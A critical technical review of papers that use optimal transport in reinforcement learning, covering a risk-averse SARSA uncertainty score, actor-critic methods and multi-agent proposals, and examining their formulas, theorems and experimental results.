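In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Shahrooei and Baheri have also titled *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, the agent treats an action as unsafe if its consequences are hard to predict. This method needs no risk distribution, so it could be useful where nobody can say in advance which states are dangerous.

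The method modifies SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose update uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. In each state, it turns the current value estimates of the available actions into probabilities $q_i$, and the new target values into probabilities $p_i$. It then computes a transport plan $\Gamma$ from the first distribution to the second. The uncertainty score of action $i$ is

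$$U_i = \frac{\left|\sum_{b\ne i}\Gamma_{ib} - \sum_{b\ne i}\Gamma_{bi}\right|}{W(q,p)}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the probability leaving action $i$ and the probability arriving there, and the denominator is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q - \beta U$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

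Shahrooei and Baheri illustrate this with four actions and $\beta = 0.5$. The following probabilities reproduce their scores, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.32. The current values already add up to 1, so they serve as both $Q$ and $q$.

| Action | Current | Target | Change | Score $U$ | $Q - 0.5\,U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | +0.07 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.375 | 0.113 |
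| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 | 0.781 | −0.291 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.625 | 0.088 |

Ordinary SARSA chooses action 4, which has the highest value, while the risk-averse version chooses action 2. Action 3 has the highest risk score because its target value is much better than its current estimate. The score depends on the size of a change but not its direction, so an improvement raises it as much as an equally large decline.

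The score can be computed without a transport plan. Under any plan, the probability that stays at action $i$ plus the probability that leaves it equals $q_i$, and the probability that stays plus the probability that arrives equals $p_i$. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels the part that stays, so the numerator is $|q_i-p_i|$. The ground cost affects only the denominator, which is the same for every action in a state, so changing the ground cost can't change which action in that state has the highest score.

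Shahrooei and Baheri define the ground cost only in general terms, as a power of the distance between two points. The scores in their example fit the simplest choice, a cost of 0 for leaving probability where it is and 1 for moving it to any other action. The optimal plan then moves only the excess probability from actions whose probability falls, so the exact Wasserstein distance equals total variation, which in the example is (0.07 + 0.12 + 0.25 + 0.20)/2 = 0.32. This cost treats every pair of actions alike, so it ignores the geometry that motivates using transport. In their test with a rover that could move in eight compass directions, it would make north as far from northeast as from south. Shahrooei and Baheri list the computation needed to find a transport plan in each state as a limitation, but with this cost the exact score takes only a few subtractions and a sum.

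Dividing by total variation also makes the scores in a state always add up to 2. If learning made every change in the table 100 times smaller, the scores would stay the same, so the penalty doesn't fade as the estimates settle. The Sinkhorn approximation can weaken this effect, because its smoothed cost doesn't fall to zero when the changes do.

Shahrooei and Baheri say that the score captures randomness in the environment, which more experience cannot remove. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a detector of unstable value estimates. Their description fits the formula better, because early in learning even an action with perfectly predictable results may have an estimate far from its target.

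An action can also be predictable and harmful. If a robot damages a cable whenever it drives over one, but the reward doesn't reflect the damage, the action's value estimate soon settles and the action scores as safe. A penalty in the reward would keep the robot away from the cable, but ordinary SARSA would learn from that penalty too.

This matters for the paper's safety theorem. Shahrooei and Baheri claim that, for a large enough $\beta$, the long-run probability of being in a dangerous state is at most $c$ times that of ordinary SARSA, for some constant $c$ below 1. In the proof, they assume that actions leading to dangerous states accumulate higher uncertainty scores, but nothing in the definition of the score refers to danger. The theorem fails when there are only two actions, because any probability that one gains the other loses, so their scores are always equal. The agent then behaves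 exactly like ordinary SARSA for every $\beta$, and the risk doesn't fall.

### Results on three tasks

Shahrooei and Baheri tested the method on three tasks with 50 random seeds each. The first was a grid-world in which slippery cells gave a random reward between −12 and 10. If every value in that range is equally likely, these cells have the same average reward as an ordinary step, −1, but are more variable. On the 10 by 10 grid with low uncertainty, the risk-averse agent had an average return of −12.0, compared with −13.4 for Q-learning and −15.7 for SARSA, though the standard deviations were between 12 and 18. Maps of the visited cells also show that the risk-averse agent entered slippery cells less often. This is good evidence that the method avoids variability, which is what the score should detect.

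Cliff walking is closer to a test of safety. The agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and a trap region beside the cliff forces it downwards whatever it does. It loses 49 points for falling and earns 101 for reaching the goal. In the third task, a rover crosses terrain with obstacles that it can't see directly. The baseline for this task is SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that spreads each update over recently visited states. The table gives the average number of failures, meaning falls in cliff walking and collisions for the rover.

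| Task | SARSA or SARSA(λ) | Q-learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 10×7, low uncertainty | 72.74 | 61.46 | 21.74 |
| Cliff, 10×7, high uncertainty | 196.94 | 77.56 | 30.14 |
| Cliff, 30×21, high uncertainty | 523.64 | 362.66 | 196.48 |
| Rover, 10×10, low uncertainty | 2,805.73 | not tested | 2,663.48 |
| Rover, 10×10, high uncertainty | 9,039.29 | not tested | 8,948.18 |
| Rover, 30×30, high uncertainty | 30,026.71 | not tested | 30,026.71 |

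The cliff results are the best in Baheri's work on risk. On the small grid with low uncertainty, failures were 70% lower than with SARSA and 65% lower than with Q-learning, and the average return was 88.0, compared with 72.5 and 74.6. The paper's text gives the reductions as 35% and 30%, which doesn't match its table. Those figures look like the percentages of failures that remained, with the two baselines swapped. On the large grid, the reduction in failures relative to Q-learning shrinks to 46%, which is still substantial.

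The agent probably succeeds because the dangerous states near the cliff also have unstable values. One wrong step there turns an expected gain into a large loss, so the estimates vary widely and the score rises. The rewards also penalise falling, so the agent doesn't have to learn from unpredictability alone that the cliff is bad.

On the rover task, the method made little difference. Collisions fell by 5% with low uncertainty and by 1% with high uncertainty. With high uncertainty, the return was also lower than the baseline's (−264.0 compared with −247.7). On the largest map, the collision counts are identical to two decimal places although the returns differ, which may be a reporting error. Shahrooei and Baheri suggest that the score becomes unreliable when different states produce similar observations. That is a serious limitation for robots, which rarely observe their surroundings completely.

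None of the baselines was designed for safety, even though the paper took its tasks from work on safe or risk-averse learning. For the grid-world, Shahrooei and Baheri cite a 2013 paper by Gehring and Precup that uses the absolute size of the temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimate and its target, to guide exploration. Gehring and Precup's method would have been an especially useful baseline, because it also responds to changing value estimates but doesn't use optimal transport.

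### Actor-critic methods

Two further papers from 2025 use transport in actor-critic learning, and neither measures safety. *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic*, by Shahrooei and Baheri, trains a pessimistic policy, which uses the lower of two value estimates, and an optimistic one, which favours actions whose two estimates have a high average or differ widely. The agent explores with the barycentre of these policies, starting at the pessimistic one and gradually giving the optimistic one more weight. Over five seeds, it had a higher average return than three other methods on three of four simulated locomotion tasks. On the fourth, which uses a four-legged robot, it scored 5,565, below the 5,867 of an earlier optimistic method.

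Shahrooei and Baheri suggest that the cautious start might help avoid catastrophic failures early in training. But the pessimism applies to value estimates rather than hazards, and a barycentre can itself be dangerous. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their equal-weight barycentre steers straight at it.

*Wasserstein Adaptive Value Estimation for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, or WAVE, damps unstable value estimates by penalizing its critic, the component that estimates values, in proportion to the Sinkhorn distance between its current and previous distributions of estimates. The penalty weight starts at 2.0 and decays towards 0.3 once the agent's average reward passes a threshold. Across two standard control tasks and a navigation task, Baheri, Shahrooei and Salgarkar report about 25% more reward than TD3, a widely used actor-critic method.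 Their convergence theorem assumes that the critic's loss function is strongly convex, meaning it has a single minimum and no flat regions, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for neural networks. The penalty also doesn't account for which states the values belong to, so if two states swapped their estimates, the exact Wasserstein distance would be zero even though both estimates had changed.

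In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) apply optimal transport to the environment instead. They limit how far the probabilities of the next state may move from those seen in training, and train the agent to satisfy a safety constraint under the worst change within that limit.

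## Proposals for multi-agent reinforcement learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, such as a fleet of robots in one warehouse. In January 2024, Baheri and Kochenderfer proposed using optimal transport there to align the agents' policies, share resources, adjust learning rates when the environment changes, split up large problems and save energy. Their paper is a short survey and research agenda, with formulas for the first three proposals and no experiments. Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that the paper discusses the potential of optimal transport "at a high level".

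### Policy alignment

Agents with a common goal can still get in each other's way. If one robot drives clockwise round a narrow loop of aisles and another drives anticlockwise, they will meet head-on, and agreeing on a direction would solve the problem. Baheri and Kochenderfer represent each agent's behaviour by its visitation distribution $\mu_i$ over states and actions, and propose making these distributions as similar as possible:

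$$\min\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\ne i} W_p(\mu_i,\mu_j)$$

The two robots visit the same cells but move through them in opposite directions, so a ground cost that includes actions would detect the disagreement.

Baheri and Kochenderfer call this policy alignment. They use the term both for agents behaving alike and for agents working towards a team goal, but the formula measures only how alike the agents are. It has no reward term, so agents that all stand still in the same spot reach the lowest possible value, zero. In AI safety, alignment usually means that an AI system does what people intend, and a fleet of robots could behave identically without doing that, for example by crushing the goods.

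For some tasks, lowering the Wasserstein distance between agents makes the team worse. Suppose two agents have to cover sites at positions 0 and 10, and each agent's state is its own position. The distance is 10 when each agent takes one site and 0 when both go to the same site and leave the other uncovered, so minimizing it favors the worse outcome. Total variation would favor the same outcome, since it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The problem is therefore the goal of making the agents similar rather than the choice of distance.

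Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, show which tasks have this structure. In one case, a task's score is the most effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest score across the tasks. If each agent must pick one task and there are at least as many agents as tasks, a specialised team gets 1 and a team of identical agents gets 0. The two-site task is the smallest example. If a task instead needs every agent to contribute, such as lifting a heavy crate, specialising brings no gain, and Baheri and Kochenderfer's objective does no harm.

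Other researchers use nearly the same quantity to measure useful differences between agents. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) compare the actions each pair of agents would take given the same observation, and average the Wasserstein distance over all pairs. In simulated football, teams of identical agents often learned to chase the ball all at once. In one five-a-side version, these teams scored an average of 0.75, where 1 means scoring in every match. Teams with a controlled amount of diversity scored about 1 and developed a goalkeeper. More diversity wasn't always better. In a two-a-side version, a diversity level of 0.2 beat both 0.1 and 0.5. Zhu and colleagues also describe methods for learning varied skills that maximise a sum of pairwise Wasserstein distances, the opposite of what Baheri and Kochenderfer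 propose.

A visitation distribution also leaves out timing. Suppose the two agents can jump between the sites and swap places at every step. Each spends half its time at 0 and half at 10, so the distance between their long-run distributions is zero, although they always cover both sites. If they jump together instead, the distance is still zero, but one site is always empty. Comparing the agents' individual distributions can't distinguish these two cases.

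### Sharing resources

Agents may also have to share a limited resource, such as battery charge or spare parts. Baheri and Kochenderfer write $\nu$ for the distribution of the supply and $\mu_i$ for agent $i$'s demand, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_p(\nu,\mu_i).$$

Optimal transport is a natural tool for this problem, but the formula matches the whole supply to each agent separately, so it doesn't divide the supply between them.

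For example, half the spare parts may be in a depot at position 0 and half in a depot at position 10. Agent 1 needs parts only at 0, and agent 2 needs the same number only at 10. Each agent should use its nearest depot, at no transport cost. Under the formula, agent 1's plan brings all the parts to 0, and agent 2's plan brings all the same parts to 10. Each plan moves half the parts 10 units, at a transport cost of 5, so the total is 10. The total is also fixed once supply and demand are given, so the agents have nothing to choose.

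A single transport plan from the supply to the agents' combined demand would fix this. In the example, the combined demand is half at 0 and half at 10, so the cost is zero. Shortages would still have to be handled separately, because probability distributions always add up to 1, whatever the number of parts. Baheri and Kochenderfer suggest that their approach also brings fairness, but the sum of costs is the same for a split of 5 and 5 as for one of 0 and 10.

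### Learning rates in a changing environment

When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing because the others change their behaviour. Baheri and Kochenderfer propose that an agent should learn faster when its environment is changing quickly and more slowly when it is stable. They set the learning rate by how far the agent's state distribution moves between two time steps:

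$$\alpha_t^i = f\left(W_p(\mu_t^i,\mu_{t+1}^i)\right)$$

The function $f$, which they leave open, converts the distance into a learning rate, with larger shifts meant to give faster learning.

An agent's own learning also changes its state distribution. If a robot alone in an unchanging warehouse discovers a shorter route, it starts visiting different cells, and the rule raises its learning rate as if the warehouse had changed. The faster learning may then shift the distribution further. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nkhumise and colleagues that uses the distance between successive visitation distributions to assess how efficiently an agent learns. A large distance may therefore reflect the agent's learning more than a change in its environment.

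The rule can also miss a real change. If the warehouse moves its loading bay but the robot keeps driving to the old one, its state distribution stays the same and the learning rate stays low when the robot has the most to learn. A better signal would be a change in the rewards and next states that follow the same action in the same state. The rule also has a timing problem because the rate for step $t$ depends on the distribution at step $t+1$, which may itself depend on the update. Using the last two observed distributions would avoid this.

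### Splitting large problems and saving energy

For large teams, Baheri and Kochenderfer suggest dividing the states and actions into subsets, each managed by a group of agents. Each group would solve a smaller transport problem, and higher layers would coordinate the groups. They argue that using Wasserstein distances throughout would keep the local goals consistent with the global one. But using the same kind of distance doesn't ensure this. In a warehouse, for instance, one group could clear its own aisles by pushing pallets into another group's zone. A working method would need a rule for such effects, and the paper doesn't give one.

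The energy proposal is to weight the Wasserstein distance by energy use. The system could then send computing tasks to agents with energy to spare, or delay the tasks until off-peak hours. This is a sensible use of a ground cost, because the optimal plan would be the one that uses the least energy. The savings would have to exceed the energy needed to keep computing new plans.

### Consensus through a barycentre

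Baheri developed the first proposal into an algorithm in *Wasserstein-Barycenter Consensus for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which he first presented as a workshop poster at ICML 2025. The algorithm compares each agent's visitation distribution with the barycentre $\mu^*$ of the team's distributions, instead of comparing every pair of agents. The ground cost is the distance between two states plus $\beta$ times the distance between two actions.

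In each round, the agents act and record which state-action pairs they visit. The algorithm computes the barycentre with the Sinkhorn approximation, and each agent then adjusts its policy to increase

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[R] - \lambda\, W_{p,\varepsilon}^p(\mu_i,\mu^*),$$

where $R$ is the team reward and $W_{p,\varepsilon}$ is the smoothed transport distance. The weight $\lambda$ starts high, to bring the agents together quickly, and then falls to let them specialise. Zhu and colleagues describe the barycentre as a "soft team average" and note that agents with different actions would first need a common space in which to compare them. The printed updates for the barycentre contain none of the agents' distributions, so the result could not depend on what the agents do. This is presumably an error in the write-up.

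The reward term partly answers the two-site objection. Suppose that covering both sites adds $b$ to the team reward, that $p$ is 2, that transport compares only positions, and that smoothing is negligible. With one agent at each site, the barycentre is at 5 and each agent incurs a penalty of $25\lambda$. With both at one site, there is no penalty. Splitting up is therefore better if $b$ exceeds $25\lambda$, which is 12.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, as in Baheri's experiment. If the sites were twice as far apart, the threshold would be four times as high, although the task would be no less important.

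Agents that start together may also stay together when splitting up would be better. If both are at 0, the barycentre is at 0 too, and it stays there while the agents update. The first to move to 10 faces a penalty of $100\lambda$, or 50. With a bonus of 30, both agents would do better apart, but neither gains by moving first. Moving first becomes worthwhile when $\lambda$ is below 0.3, so Baheri's plan to reduce the weight over time is important for tasks that need different roles.

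### The convergence theorems

Baheri's main theorem is that each update reduces the largest distance between any two agents to at most $\kappa = 1-\alpha\lambda C$ times its previous value, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $C$ is a positive constant. The theorem assumes a compact state-action space, bounded rewards, and rewards and policy gradients that don't change too abruptly. All the agents would then converge to the same distribution, which conflicts with the aim of letting them specialise.

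The proof doesn't establish this. It includes the penalty, which draws the agents together, but leaves out the reward, which may push them apart. It also ends with the factor $2(1-\alpha\lambda C)$ instead of the one in the theorem. If $\alpha\lambda C$ is 0.1, the distance should fall to at most 90% of its previous value according to the theorem, but the bound in the proof allows it to grow by up to 80%. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent's visitation distribution depends on the whole team's policies. If one robot blocks a corridor and another has to take a different route, the second robot's distribution changes even though its policy doesn't.

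Baheri's experiment provides a counterexample if the targets stay fixed. Each agent's state includes the position of its assigned target, which no policy can change. Two agents with targets 10 units apart always have distributions at least 10 units apart.

A second theorem states that the error in estimating the barycentre shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of samples from each agent, but the proof doesn't establish this rate. Its bound contains a term proportional to $m^{(d-1)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state-action space. This term stays constant in one dimension and grows with more data in higher ones. The theorem also assumes that every agent visits every part of the space, which rules out an agent that goes to its site and stays there. Baheri acknowledges that the assumptions rarely hold in complex control tasks.

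### The navigation experiment

Baheri tested the algorithm on three agents moving on a plane. Each agent could stay still or move in one of four directions. Its reward was minus the distance to its assigned target, with a further penalty for coming too close to another agent. The main baseline was independent PPO, in which each agent learns on its own with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. A second baseline used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to encourage similar policies, and a third used one network for all the agents.

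Baheri reports roughly a twofold improvement over independent PPO and a 50% improvement over the Kullback–Leibler method. Since the reward is never positive, a twofold improvement presumably means the average loss was about half as large. He also reports better results than with the shared network but gives no percentage. He doesn't state how many random seeds he used.

The agents did become more alike. In one example state, the independent agents each preferred a different action: right with probability 0.42, stay with 0.63 and up with 0.58. The agents trained with the barycentre all preferred right, with probabilities of 0.51, 0.56 and 0.60.

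This agreement doesn't show that the method can handle a task like the two-site one. Each agent knows its own target, so all three can follow the same rule, "go to your target", and still end up in different places. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of separate policies disappears when agents' observations are rich enough for identical policies to produce different behaviour. A harder test would leave the targets unassigned, so the agents had to divide them up. Baheri lists as limitations the use of a single small environment and the lack of tests for sensitivity to $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the smoothing schedule.

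### Computational cost with many agents

Baheri and Kochenderfer name computation as the main obstacle to all five proposals. Calculating optimal transport takes more computation as the state and action spaces grow, and the system has to repeat the calculation as the agents learn. Baheri and Kochenderfer suggest using the Sinkhorn approximation, training machine-learning models to predict the result of a transport calculation, and dividing the work among clusters of agents.

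The amount of computation also grows with the number of pairs. A team of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and one of 500 has 124,750. Ray's *Graph-SND* (2026) shows that sampling pairs can avoid most of this computation for the diversity measure that Bettini and colleagues use. In a training run with 100 agents, a random tenth of the pairs gave almost the same average as all of them, in about a tenth of the time. With 500 agents, the calculation took 1.6 seconds instead of 15.5. The same sampling would work for Baheri and Kochenderfer's pairwise objective, though each comparison would take just as long.

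A barycentre needs only one comparison per agent, but each comparison can still be large. On a map of 100 cells, one agent has 100 possible positions, so the Sinkhorn procedure must handle 10,000 pairs of positions. Three agents together have a million possible joint positions, which gives a trillion pairs. Zhu and colleagues describe a choice between joint distributions, which capture coordination but scale poorly, and separate ones, which need less computation but may miss how the agents interact.

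In *Geometry-Aware Decentralized Sinkhorn for Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025), Baheri and Alireza Vahid, also at RIT, return to the problem and remove the central computer. Each agent averages messages with its neighbours and sends a new one only when its own has changed enough. In simulations with 16 agents and 64 points, the result was almost indistinguishable from that of a centralised version. On larger grids, the number of messages grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The simulations didn't include a reinforcement-learning task.

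However, the paper defines the centralised version by the same update, which doesn't compute a barycentre. If every agent has 90% of its probability at one point and 10% at another, the barycentre should be that same distribution with very little smoothing. The printed update settles at 75% and 25% instead, because it uses one shared scaling vector where the usual procedure keeps a separate one for each agent.
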